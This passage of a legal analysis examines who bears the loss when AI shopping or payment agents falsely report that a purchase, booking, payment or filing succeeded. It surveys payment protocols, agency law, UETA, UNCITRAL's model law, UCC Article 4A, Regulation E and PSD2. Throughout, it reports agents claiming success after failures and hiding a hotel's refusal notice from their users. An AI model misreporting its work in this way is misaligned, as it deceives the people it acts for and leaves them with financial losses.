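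Visa introduced its **Trusted Agent Protocol** in October 2025 to help merchants tell approved shopping agents from hostile bots. The agent signs its requests to the merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature. The signature can prove which agent sent a request and when, but not what the merchant did with it. Visa has a separate rule on a cardholder's responsibility for an agent's purchases.

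Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and announced it in March 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, the system is meant to link the consumer's identity, instructions and the outcome of the transaction in one tamper-resistant record. Such a record could help a victim of a false completion report, but Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the system more narrowly. The core elements he lists are a link between the user and a cryptographic key, a statement of what the user intended, and a way to show each party only the data it needs. They don't include a statement by the merchant that it completed the order.

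Coinbase introduced x402 in 2025 for payments in digital currency, often for data or online services. The seller's server responds to a request with the web's "payment required" code and a price. The agent sends back a signed payment, and once it settles, the server sends the product and a transaction identifier. Anyone can look up that identifier on the public blockchain, so the user can check the payment without trusting the agent, the seller or a bank. The blockchain does not show whether the seller delivered anything.

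EMVCo (2026), which manages technical standards for card payments, released a draft framework for agent payments in September 2026 and asked for comments by the end of that month. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on the subject, says it proposes shared "Intent Services" where payment companies could register and retrieve what a consumer has authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with a grocery limit of $300 a month, whose fourth purchase might exceed the limit even though the card is still valid. To keep a correct total, such a service would presumably have to track which purchases succeeded, so it could become a useful independent record if the draft is adopted.

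| System | What it mainly proves | Who confirms the outcome | Where the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | What the user authorised | The processor and merchant, in signed receipts | The wallet for the payment, the merchant for the order |
| ACP | The state of the checkout | The merchant | The merchant's order page |
| UCP | The terms of the purchase | The merchant, in order updates | The merchant's order record |
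| Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent sent the request | Nobody within the protocol | The merchant or card issuer |
| Verifiable Intent | What the user approved | Unclear from the published descriptions | The merchant or card issuer |
| x402 | Payment for an online product | The blockchain, for the payment only | The public blockchain |
| EMVCo draft | What the user authorised over time | Not settled | Not yet available |

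A smaller company, A-Comm (2026), has published an evidence standard that follows the transaction further, from the moment an AI platform shows a product, through payment authorisation, to fulfilment. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so later changes are detectable, but the hashes don't show whether what the company originally recorded was correct.

### Do mandates settle disputes?

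The designers of these systems often present signed authorisation as the way to settle disputes. UCP, for example, is meant to give both sides "cryptographic evidence of exactly what was offered and what was agreed upon." This works well when the agent bought something the user didn't want. If the user set a limit of $30 and the agent spent $50, a signed mandate can prove that the agent exceeded the limit.

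Kaushik writes that people resolving a dispute need to know what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those limits. All three questions assume that a transaction took place. When an agent wrongly reports that a transaction went through, both sides usually agree about what the user wanted but need to find out whether it was done.

The early AP2 documentation rests on the same assumption. Its table of disputes covers six situations: a buyer who falsely claims fraud, a wrong item that the user approved, a wrong item that the user didn't approve, a merchant that doesn't deliver, a stolen account and an intercepted message. None involves an agent that reports a purchase it never made. The closest is the merchant that takes payment and doesn't deliver, where the evidence is the mandate, the payment confirmation and the lack of any proof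 of delivery. That evidence would help the traveller if the hotel took the money and lost the booking, but not the manufacturer, whose money never left the bank.

A mandate may still help the manufacturer in a claim against the provider. Suppose the manufacturer approved the payment on Wednesday, two days before the deadline, and the wallet rejected it minutes later, but the agent reported success. The signed mandate proves that the manufacturer approved the payment in time. Together with the rejection receipt, it shows that an accurate report would have left time to pay another way.

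Luitel, an AI specialist who reviewed these systems in August 2026, criticises AP2 because it carries evidence without deciding who bears the loss. Luitel also objects that it does not specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. The designers had already conceded the first point in version 0.1, where they wrote that every payment network would define its own liability contracts and that their table of disputes was only a guide. According to the current documentation, AP2 similarly aims to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish their own liability rules.

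That answer is reasonable on liability, since a technical standard can't override the law or a bank's contract with its customer. But a standard could easily require companies to store receipts for a minimum period, so the answer is weaker on record-keeping. Version 0.2 leaves both retention and retrieval out of scope. It lists the agent, merchant, wallet, network and processor as possible sources of the records, but not the user, so a user who wants a receipt may have to ask the company whose agent made the false report.

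Luitel proposes attaching a single task reference to every request, so that investigators could match the records of the provider, merchant and payment service. The merchant would record the outcome, and the user would get a plain-language receipt stating, for example, that the agent had tried to buy something and the purchase was blocked. Such a receipt would immediately expose many false completion reports, provided that software produced it from the merchant's record and not from what the agent reported.

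As Luitel describes it, the pending AI AGENT Act would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop standards for auditable records. But it would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence from the user's request to the final outcome.

### Records to preserve

The user should collect these records as soon as they learn of the problem. The records are listed with the strongest evidence of whether the transaction took place first.

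1. **The authoritative record.** Get it directly from the bank, hotel or tax authority, with its reference numbers and the time of each change of status. If there is no entry, ask for written confirmation that a search found nothing.
2. **Signed receipts and blockchain identifiers.** Keep the original files, together with the mandates they refer to. Nobody can verify a digital signature from a screenshot.
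3. **Records from others in the transaction.** These include the processor's list of declined payments, the supplier's bank statement, the booking site's order history and any email that came straight from the merchant.
4. **The agent's log of tool calls and replies.** This can show whether the agent sent a request and whether it received an error. The provider usually holds the log and may delete it on a schedule, so the user should ask in writing for it to be kept.
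5. **The user's instructions and mandates.** They prove what the user asked for and when, but not what happened next.
6. **The agent's messages.** They are the weakest evidence that a transaction took place, but the best evidence of what the agent told the user. Save the whole conversation with its times, because any claim over the false statement will depend on the exact words.

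## Whose statement the report is: agency law and electronic agent statutes

Once the records show that a completion report was false, someone has to decide whose statement it was. No court can order a program to pay damages, so the law has to attribute the agent's words to a person or company. This is fairly easy when the hotel's chat agent confirms a room that doesn't exist, because the hotel put the agent there to speak to guests. It is much harder when the manufacturer's own assistant tells the manufacturer that it has paid an invoice.

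### Why software is not a legal agent

US lawyers usually start with the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the common law. Under § 1.01, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. A computer program is not a person and cannot consent. The comments on § 1.04, which defines "person", treat a program as an instrument of its user, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly.

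An employer can sometimes disown a promise by showing that the employee had no authority to make it. That defence fits a program poorly, because actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and a program has no beliefs for a court to examine. A hotel that argues its chat agent had no authority to confirm rooms is in effect arguing that its equipment malfunctioned.

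Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, conclude that agency law is a useful guide to the problems software designers should prevent, but a poor direct fit for AI agents. The conference paper *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI agent cannot even be a subagent, meaning someone the main agent appoints to help, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and a program has no assets. It instead proposes treating the provider as the user's legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does.

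That would make a false completion report the provider's own report to its principal. But the provider would have to agree to act for the user, and terms of use often deny any such relationship. An article in Communications of the ACM instead proposes recognising sophisticated programs as legal agents, so that established agency law could protect users and third parties. This would do little for the manufacturer if its only claim were against an agent with no money.

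### How US statutes attribute what software does

Statutes avoid the problem by attributing a program's acts to a person without treating the program as a common-law agent. The main one is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), issued in 1999 by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

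Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without human review. The drafters had in mind software that follows preset instructions, and called it a tool of the person who uses it. But they foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to read the definition accordingly. So an agent built on a language model probably qualifies.

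Two other sections of UETA do most of the work:

- **Section 9** attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person". The official comment includes acts of the person's electronic agent, so that nobody can ascribe the record to the machine.
- **Section 14** allows electronic agents to form a contract with each other, or with an individual, even if nobody reviewed what they did.

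UETA also covers the performance of existing contracts. If the manufacturer's assistant emails the supplier saying that it has sent the money, § 9 attributes that email to the manufacturer. Under § 9(b), the email's legal effect depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act, using an electronic agent does not by itself invalidate a contract, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (15 U.S.C. § 7001(h)). The provision gives no test for attribution. Proskauer notes that New York's own electronic signature law doesn't mention electronic agents, so a court there might rely on E-SIGN or UETA's comments.

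### When the agent reports to its own user

These statutes work well for messages between a business and outsiders, but badly for messages from an agent to the person who set it a task. If everything the manufacturer's assistant writes is the manufacturer's statement, then a false report from the assistant to the manufacturer counts as the manufacturer misleading itself.

UETA's comment on § 9 attributes a record to the person "operating or programing the machine", but doesn't address cases where those are different people. The comment on § 14 similarly traces the intention behind an automated contract to the machine's "programing and use". Proskauer notes that the developer of an AI tool may have different intentions from its user, for instance if the tool favours a shop that pays the developer. In the invoice case, the manufacturer chose the task, but the provider wrote the instructions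 that shape the agent's reports.

The best argument for attributing the report to the provider is that reporting results is part of the service the manufacturer pays for under their contract. When the provider's software sends a report, it is performing the provider's side of that contract, so § 9 can treat the report as the provider's record. This is an inference from the text, not an established rule. The argument is weaker if the manufacturer runs a downloaded model on its own computers with its own instructions, because the manufacturer is then the operator and, in large part, the programmer.

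### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide that is clearer than UETA on several of these questions. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. A separate Commonwealth model law, described in Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, is meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts.

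Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties to a contract have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on a procedure, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. The UNCITRAL guide defines "action" broadly enough to include statements made while performing a contract, so Article 7 covers a false "we have paid".

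The guide identifies a system's user by considering who deployed it, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, the nature of the contract, and trade practice. For a report to the manufacturer, control of the system may suggest that the provider is the user. But the guide also states that the Model Law does not cover the relationship between a system's user and the company that supplies it as a service, leaving any claim against that company to other law.

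Article 8, which is optional, limits when the other party can rely on an unexpected action. Both of these conditions must hold:

1. The party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected.

A hotel would struggle to use this rule against a traveller. Published tests have shown that AI agents sometimes report success after a failure, so the hotel would find it hard to argue that a false confirmation was unforeseeable. A routine confirmation of an ordinary room also gives the traveller no reason for suspicion. The rule might help the hotel if the agent had confirmed an obviously implausible booking, such as the presidential suite for $5.

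| False report | Whose statement it probably is | What attribution leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's agent tells the traveller that a room is booked | The hotel's | Whether the message formed a contract, and whether the hotel is liable for it |
| The manufacturer's assistant tells the supplier that it has paid | The manufacturer's | Whether the supplier reasonably relied on it |
| The hotel's agent confirms a room to the traveller's assistant, which passes the message on | The hotel's, if the assistant repeated it accurately | Whether the hotel should answer for a message it sent to software |
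| The manufacturer's assistant tells the manufacturer that it has paid | Unsettled, but the provider's if the provider runs the service | Whether the provider owed a duty to report accurately, and whether its terms limit the claim |

The guide explicitly distinguishes attribution from liability. Attribution identifies the person behind a message, usually as a preliminary step, and other law determines whether that person has to pay for the harm.

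### What the statutes cannot create

Electronic transactions laws remove an objection to transactions that software carries out, but they don't create a transaction that never happened. UETA's drafters stressed that it is "NOT a general contracting statute", and § 14 leaves the terms of a contract to the ordinary law that applies to it. If the manufacturer's agent never sent a payment instruction, § 14 has nothing to validate. Likewise, if the designer's agent never submitted the tax return, no rule of attribution can make its report count as a filing.

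The hotel's agent is different, because its message may form a contract. Suppose the traveller asks for a room on stated dates at a stated price, and the hotel's agent replies that the room is booked. Those messages could be an offer and an acceptance, since § 14 allows an electronic agent and an individual to form a contract. The hotel might then break that contract by not providing the room, even though its reservation system shows no booking. If the traveller's own assistant invents a confirmation, no contract is formed, because the hotel has not accepted anything.

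The hotel might reply that the contract was a mistake. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, summarise the usual US test for a mistake by one party. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that harms the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of the mistake. Either the other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. A hotel that chose to let software confirm rooms will probably have trouble showing that it did not bear the risk.

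### Does UETA let users undo an agent's mistake?

Section 10(2) of UETA sometimes lets people escape the consequences of a mistake they made in an automated transaction. The mistake must be "an error made by the individual", and the electronic agent they were using must be that "of another person". The right applies only if the electronic agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. After discovering the error, the individual must promptly notify the other side and take reasonable steps to return anything received, and must not have benefited from it.

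Read literally, this protects a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation screen. The human made the error, and the software belonged to the shop. The official comment supports this reading, stating that the paragraph "applies only to errors made by individuals" and calling a mistake by the electronic agent a "system error". Such an error falls under § 10(1) if the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it. Otherwise the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake, determine its effect.

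Section 10(2) covers only the user's own errors, but some commentators read it much more broadly. Stern and Greenwood discuss a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They say § 10(2) gives customers a right to reverse such transactions if the agent provided no means of preventing or correcting the error, and that a provider's contract cannot remove this right. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise describes a right to avoid transactions entered into by agents, "even if the user made the error."

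Section 10 concerns errors in transmissions "between parties to a transaction", and the "other person" in § 10(2) is the one who received the mistaken record and may have to take the goods back, normally the shop. On the broad reading, a shop could lose a sale because the buyer's software failed, even if nothing was wrong with the shop's website. The broad reading does have some support. The drafters wanted to give businesses that use electronic agents an incentive to build in safeguards, which are at least as necessary in a provider's agent as on a shop's website. A user who gives a vague instruction has arguably also made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent.

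The narrow reading therefore fits the text better, although Stern and Greenwood describe the practical effect of UETA's error rules as "largely untested." State versions also vary. The Maine Statutes (2026) refer to the electronic agent of "a person" instead of "another person", which could cover the user's own agent, but they still require an error by the individual.

Neither reading helps with a typical false completion report. Avoiding a transaction returns the parties to their position before it, and the manufacturer, traveller and designer are already in that position. If the manufacturer is a company, it can't use § 10(2) anyway, because the section gives the right to avoid only to individuals.

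### A refusal that only the agent has seen

An agent may be correctly told of a problem with a booking and still report that the booking went through. Suppose a hotel holds a room for a traveller, but the card payment fails. On Monday the hotel emails the traveller's assistant that it will release the room unless it receives another card by Wednesday. The assistant tells the traveller that everything is booked. When the traveller arrives, the hotel says it gave notice.

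Section 15 of UETA gives the hotel a good argument. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an electronic record is received when it enters a system that the recipient has designated or uses for records of that type, provided the recipient can retrieve it and the system can process it. Under § 15(e), this is true even if no individual knows the record has arrived. The drafters compare this to someone receiving a letter in the post and never reading it.

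The traveller should therefore check where the hotel sent the refusal. If the assistant gave the hotel the traveller's usual email address, the traveller has probably received the refusal. If it went only into a technical log on the provider's servers, which the traveller couldn't open, the traveller can argue that it never reached a system from which they could retrieve it. Under § 15(f), an automatic acknowledgement from the assistant's mailbox would prove that something arrived, but not that its contents matched what the hotel sent.

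UETA does not apply to a bank transfer to the extent that the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on such transfers govern it, so the manufacturer's dispute with its bank may depend on different notice rules.

Receiving a message is also different from knowing what it contains. Some legal rules depend on knowledge, such as those on deliberate lies or on unreasonably failing to limit a loss after learning of a problem. With a human travel agent, agency law would usually impute to the principal what the agent knows about matters material to the agent's duties, at least in the principal's dealings with third parties. The traveller would therefore have notice of the hotel's email even if the agent never mentioned it.

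The same rule makes sense for software because the traveller chose the assistant and benefits from using it, while the hotel cannot know what the assistant tells its user. Without imputation, people could escape the effect of unwelcome notices by having software read their mail. It would also be odd for a message to bind the traveller when sent to a human assistant but not when sent to a program.

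But imputation was designed for agents who have a legal duty to pass information on. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on US agency law, argues that AI agents cannot fulfil a human agent's duty of disclosure and that liability cannot deter them from breaching it. Kolt (2026) sees a central problem in the gap between what an AI agent knows and what its user knows, and doubts that conventional monitoring will solve it. If a human agent had hidden the hotel's email, the traveller could also sue that agent, but with an AI agent the traveller would have to find a claim against the provider.

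UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule on what a person knows or intends when an automated system acts for them. One suggestion was to infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which they put it into operation. The group left the rule out because national laws and situations vary so much. Judges therefore have to decide the question.

The most sensible approach is to treat receipt of a notice and knowledge of its contents as separate questions. If the hotel's terms require only that it send notice to the address the traveller supplied, the traveller should bear the risk that the assistant misreports it. If a rule depends on what the traveller actually knew, a court should not treat the traveller as knowing the opposite of what the assistant reported. The assistant's provider also should not be able to defend itself by arguing that the user knew of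 a refusal through the agent that concealed it. The rule that imputes an agent's knowledge to its user governs the user's dealings with outsiders, and the provider is not an outsider to its own agent's report.

Notice can also work against a business that uses an agent. If the traveller tells the hotel's chat agent that the room is for a trade fair, the hotel may have received that information even though no employee saw it. In *EVRA*, the Swiss bank avoided liability for the lost profits largely because it could not have known what a failed payment could cost. A manufacturer that tells its assistant "if this is late, we lose the contract" could argue that this warning, now in the provider's system, gave the provider notice of the risk. The provider would reply that it can't be expected to read every customer's instructions.

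### Statutes that bar blaming the AI

In California, a business that accepts that its agent's words were legally its own cannot then avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted independently. California Civil Code section 1714.46, which the legislature passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff."

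The section could apply to either kind of agent. A hotel sued over its chat agent is a defendant that used AI, and a provider sued by the manufacturer is one that developed or modified it. The section would also apply to the manufacturer if the supplier sued it over the assistant's false email. The text does not limit "harm" to physical injury, so the term appears to include financial loss. But the definition of AI requires a system that infers from its input how to produce its output, which may exclude a simple chatbot that selects from fixed replies.

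The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted." Opponents had worried that it would keep out all evidence of how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025, and California Legislature (2025) describes the amendments as clarifying the bill's effect on defences and evidence. The final text expressly preserves other defences, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The provider could therefore argue that the manufacturer ignored a warning to check its bank account, or that losing a whole supply contract was not a foreseeable result of one false report.

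The statute doesn't give anyone a new right to compensation either. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, explains that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. It also found no example of a defendant winning with the autonomy defence, although Air Canada tried a similar argument in *Moffatt*. The new section mainly saves claimants from arguing about a defence that would probably have failed anyway.

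Utah's rule is narrower but addresses false statements more directly. Under its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as enacted in 2024, a business accused of violating a consumer protection statute enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement or committed the offending act. A hotel accused under such a statute could not blame its chat agent for a deceptive confirmation, but the Act would not help a manufacturer with an ordinary contract claim against its software provider.

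Article 10 of the UNCITRAL Model Law has a similar aim but applies more widely. Unless another law provides otherwise, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system. The guide extends this to breach of contract. In a country that had enacted the article, a manufacturer could therefore not excuse its late payment to the supplier merely by showing that its agent had reported the invoice as paid.

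## Payments that were never made

A payment discharges a debt when the money reaches the creditor. If the manufacturer's agent reports that it has paid the invoice but the supplier receives nothing, the manufacturer still owes the price and is late once the deadline passes. For bank transfers between US businesses, this rule comes from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on commercial dealings that the states have adopted with variations. Under § 4A-406, the manufacturer has paid when the supplier's bank accepts a payment order in the supplier's favour, so a debit from the manufacturer's account isn't enough.

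The supplier can charge whatever the contract provides for late payment, but its right to stop shipping is less certain. When goods are delivered in instalments, UCC § 2-612 lets a seller treat one default as a breach of the whole contract only if it substantially impairs the value of the whole contract. A payment four days late might not do that, but the supplier wouldn't need to show impairment if the contract made late payment a ground for termination. Under § 2-609, a supplier with good reason to doubt the next payment can make a written demand for assurance and, where commercially reasonable, withhold goods not yet paid for until it receives that assurance. The manufacturer should therefore pay at once and send the supplier confirmation from its bank rather than from its agent.

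### When the creditor believed the report

Suppose the assistant also emails the supplier on Friday to say it has sent the money, and the supplier releases another load of parts because of that email. The email probably counts as the manufacturer's own statement. The supplier can claim the price of both loads, and UCC § 2-705 may let it stop goods still in transit. If the manufacturer is solvent, the supplier may lose little more than interest. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, the supplier becomes an unsecured creditor, having given credit it never meant to give.

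Estoppel holds someone to a statement when another person has reasonably relied on it and would suffer if the speaker could now deny it. It is of limited use to the supplier, who needs to show that the invoice is unpaid. Holding the manufacturer to the words "we have paid" would not get the supplier any money. Estoppel helps a creditor mainly when the payer tries to benefit from its own failure to pay.

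Suppose a contract takes effect only once the buyer pays a deposit, the buyer's agent wrongly reports that it has paid, and the seller turns away other customers. If prices then fall, the buyer might argue that there is no contract because the deposit never arrived, but estoppel could block that argument. Similarly, if a contractor releases a lien (a claim over the property as security for the bill) because the building owner's agent wrongly reported payment, estoppel could stop the owner from relying on the release.

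The creditor's reliance must be reasonable. A bank transfer can take a day or more, so a supplier can sensibly act on a Friday email from a regular customer saying it has paid. The supplier would find it harder to justify shipping again two weeks later without checking its bank account.

Estoppel is more useful to a payer when the creditor's agent makes the mistake. If the supplier's billing agent wrongly tells the manufacturer that its payment has arrived, the manufacturer has no reason to pay again. The supplier would have trouble charging a late fee or ending the contract over the delay its message caused, though the manufacturer would normally still owe the price.

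### How far the instruction got

A payer who wants a bank to bear the loss must show what the bank did wrong, and that depends on how far the payment instruction got. The table gives the usual position.

| | The bank never received an instruction | The bank received it and did not execute it | The money came back or went to the wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US consumer account** | No claim against the bank | The bank is liable for losses it caused, with exceptions | The bank corrects its own errors |
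| **US business account** | No claim against the bank | Interest and limited expenses at most, unless the bank agreed to more | Usually a refund, unless the payer gave the wrong account number |
| **EU or UK account** | No claim against the bank, but possibly one against the provider | The bank restores the money and covers resulting interest | The bank corrects its own errors and helps trace money sent to a wrong number |

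### The bank never received an instruction

An agent's attempt to pay may fail before it places an order. Card issuers often screen online purchases with 3-D Secure. The law firm FBT Gibbons explains that an agent's connection can look suspicious because it comes from a data centre and shows no typing or screen activity. The issuer may then send a one-time code to the cardholder's phone, and the transaction times out because the agent can't read the code. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* describes major banks trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts, so bank logins may fail more often too.

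US consumers get their main protection from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. These cover accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so the manufacturer can't use them, but the designer could if an agent paid the rent from a personal account. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1693h, a bank is liable for all damages it proximately causes by failing to make a transfer correctly and on time "when properly instructed to do so by the consumer," so a bank that received no instruction has not failed in that duty.

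Regulation E's error procedure doesn't help much either. It requires banks to investigate errors such as unauthorised transfers, incorrect transfers and transfers missing from a statement, but these all involve a transfer that took place. The designer can ask the bank whether the rent payment exists and use the answer as evidence, but the bank has nothing to correct. Another section, § 1693j, suspends a consumer's debt while a system malfunction holds up an electronic payment that the creditor has agreed to accept, but only if the consumer initiated the transfer.

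The best-known protection limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers, so it does not help someone who complains that no money moved. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), by Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants contest disputed card payments, sets out the limits for debit cards and bank transfers. A consumer who reports the problem within two business days loses at most $50, and one who reports later loses up to $500. If the consumer also misses a 60-day deadline, there is no limit on losses from later transfers.

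For business accounts, Article 4A's duties apply to payment orders, which a sender must transmit to a bank. The manufacturer's position may be worse if the provider's system lost the message. Under § 4A-206, a third-party communication system that carries an order to the bank counts as the sender's agent for that purpose. It isn't settled whether an AI provider's service is such a system. If it is, then between the manufacturer and the bank, the manufacturer bears the risk of the system's errors.

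When an agent never sends a payment instruction, there is no unauthorised payment and the bank has not failed to carry out an order. The payer's remaining claim is against the agent's provider, normally under their contract or for the false statement that the payment went through.

The gap may be narrower when the provider also acts as a payment firm. Regulation E can apply to a company that provides transfer services without holding the consumer's account, but only if the company issued an "access device", such as a card or code for reaching the account, and has no agreement with the bank about that access. A consumer could argue that such a provider is liable under § 1693h for its own failure to make the transfer. The argument is untested for AI agents, and it doesn't work against a provider whose agent simply logs in with the consumer's existing password.

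EU law has a category that fits better. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) regulates payment initiation services, which place payment orders at a user's request, using an account the user holds with another firm. Many agents that pay bills by bank transfer fit this description, and a company that offers the service as a business generally needs authorisation. Under Article 46, the service must confirm to the payer, immediately after initiation, that it has successfully initiated the order with the bank. An agent that falsely reports this is misstating a fact the directive requires it to provide.

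If the payment fails, Article 90 makes the initiation service prove that the bank received the order and that no breakdown or other deficiency on the service's side was involved. This helps a payer who can't see the provider's logs. The remedy is weaker, because Article 90 mainly provides for refunds, and here the money never left the payer's account. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which implemented PSD2, also make a payment firm liable to its user for charges and interest that result from non-execution, which could include a late fee. But the provider might reply that it can't have failed to execute a transaction it never initiated.

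### The bank received the instruction and did not execute it

A consumer is in a much stronger position once the instruction reaches the bank. If the designer's bank received the instruction to pay the rent and lost it, § 1693h makes the bank liable for the landlord's late fee and any other loss the failure proximately caused. The bank has a defence if the account lacked funds, or if it took reasonable care and circumstances beyond its control caused the failure. If the bank made an unintentional error despite reasonable safeguards, the consumer can recover only the actual damages they can prove.

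Several banks' new terms make it difficult for them to object that the agent, rather than the consumer, gave the instruction. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, reports that since 24 November 2026 Wells Fargo has treated an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that several of the largest US banks have recently tightened their terms. Citi's terms treat everything an agent does as the customer's act, even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

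The banks wrote these clauses to avoid paying for agents' unwanted transfers. But if the agent's instruction counts as the customer's, a bank that fails to carry it out has failed to obey the customer. Under Wells Fargo's terms, customers also use agents at their own risk, but that wording can't remove a consumer's EFTA rights because § 1693l forbids agreements that waive them.

Businesses have far less protection. Under UCC § 4A-212, a bank has no duty to accept a payment order unless it has expressly agreed to, and most banks accept an order by executing it. If the bank promised to execute the manufacturer's payment and didn't, § 4A-305(d) makes it liable for the manufacturer's expenses in the transaction, incidental expenses and lost interest. It owes consequential damages only if it expressly agreed to them in writing.

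Without such a promise, the manufacturer may get only interest. Under section 4A-210, the bank owes interest if it neither executed the order nor gave notice of rejection on the day the order was due to be executed, and the customer had enough money in a non-interest-bearing account to cover it. Even this claim may fail if the bank sent a rejection notice that the agent received and misreported. An order the bank never accepts normally lapses after five business days, so the manufacturer shouldn't wait for it to go through.

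Once a bank accepts a payment order, § 4A-302 requires it to carry out the order properly. If the bank then causes a delay, it owes interest. If its error prevents the transfer from being completed, it also owes some expenses, but it owes lost profits only if a written agreement provides for them.

PSD2 and the UK regulations give the account holder more protection. A bank that refuses an order must normally tell the customer and, if possible, give the reason. A bank that accepts an order but fails to execute it must restore any money it took, trace the payment on request and cover any interest the customer owes as a result. Further compensation depends on national contract law. Larger businesses can agree to give up many of these rights, so their protection depends on their account terms.

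### The money came back or went to the wrong account

When a payment bounces, the agent's report may have been accurate. If the supplier has closed the account, its bank will reject the transfer and the manufacturer should get its money back, but the supplier remains unpaid in the meantime. Under Section 4A-402, a payer does not have to pay for a transfer that is never completed, and it is entitled to a refund with interest if it has already paid.

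If the manufacturer's own bank typed the wrong account number, the manufacturer doesn't have to pay for that transfer. The bank must refund it and try to recover the money from the recipient. If the agent supplied the wrong number, the manufacturer is much more likely to bear the loss. Under § 4A-207, the receiving bank can usually rely on the number, even if the name belongs to someone else, as long as it doesn't know that the two conflict. A business payer can still refuse to pay if it proves the recipient wasn't entitled to the money, unless its own bank shows that it had warned the payer that transfers might be paid by number alone. Banks commonly include that warning in their account agreements. If the manufacturer was warned, it has to recover the money from the recipient while still owing the supplier.

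For consumers, Regulation E covers an "incorrect" transfer, which helps when the bank departed from the instruction but is much less likely to help when the bank exactly followed an instruction with the wrong account number. PSD2 is similar, although it requires the payer's bank to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a credit transfer, which catches some mistakes if the agent heeds the warning.

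### *EVRA* and lost profits

In *EVRA*, a failed transfer of $27,000 led to a claim for about $2.1 million, nearly all of it lost profit. The bank had received the instruction but not carried it out, so the case would now raise Article 4A's restrictions on consequential damages. Article 4A did not exist in 1982, so Judge Richard Posner relied on *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. In *Hadley*, a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The English court refused to make the carrier pay the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill would have to stop.

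Posner applied this reasoning to the dealer's negligence claim, even though the dealer had no contract with the Swiss bank. Unlike the bank, the dealer knew that a valuable charter depended on the transfer, and it had nearly lost the same charter over an earlier late payment. It still waited until close to the deadline to order the transfer. Posner thought the party that could have avoided the loss most cheaply should bear it.

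That reasoning counts against a manufacturer that leaves an important payment until Friday afternoon, because it could have paid on Wednesday and checked the account on Thursday. But nobody had told the dealer in *EVRA* that its payment had gone through. An agent that falsely says so leads the payer to skip the precaution that Posner expected it to take.

Article 4A, whose drafters discussed *EVRA*, gives banks even more protection. Under the *Hadley* rule, a payer who warned the bank about what was at stake might recover lost profits, but § 4A-305 allows this only if the bank agreed in writing to accept the risk. This limit protects banks that receive payment orders, not the company that supplied the agent, so in a claim against that company, what it could foresee and what the manufacturer could have prevented still matter.

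### Card network rules

The card networks have moved faster than legislators, but their rules mostly govern banks. Visa says its rules govern "the participation of our financial institution clients in the Visa system." These rules affect cardholders through their card agreements and the way banks handle disputes.

Visa released a new framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). The requirements are in section 4.1.23 of the 24 October 2026 edition of Visa's rules. According to Chargeflow, agent platforms must get the cardholder's consent, follow the cardholder's criteria and make an order confirmation available for at least 120 days after processing. Section 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for any actions by an "Agentic Payment Provider", Visa's term for the company running the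 agent.

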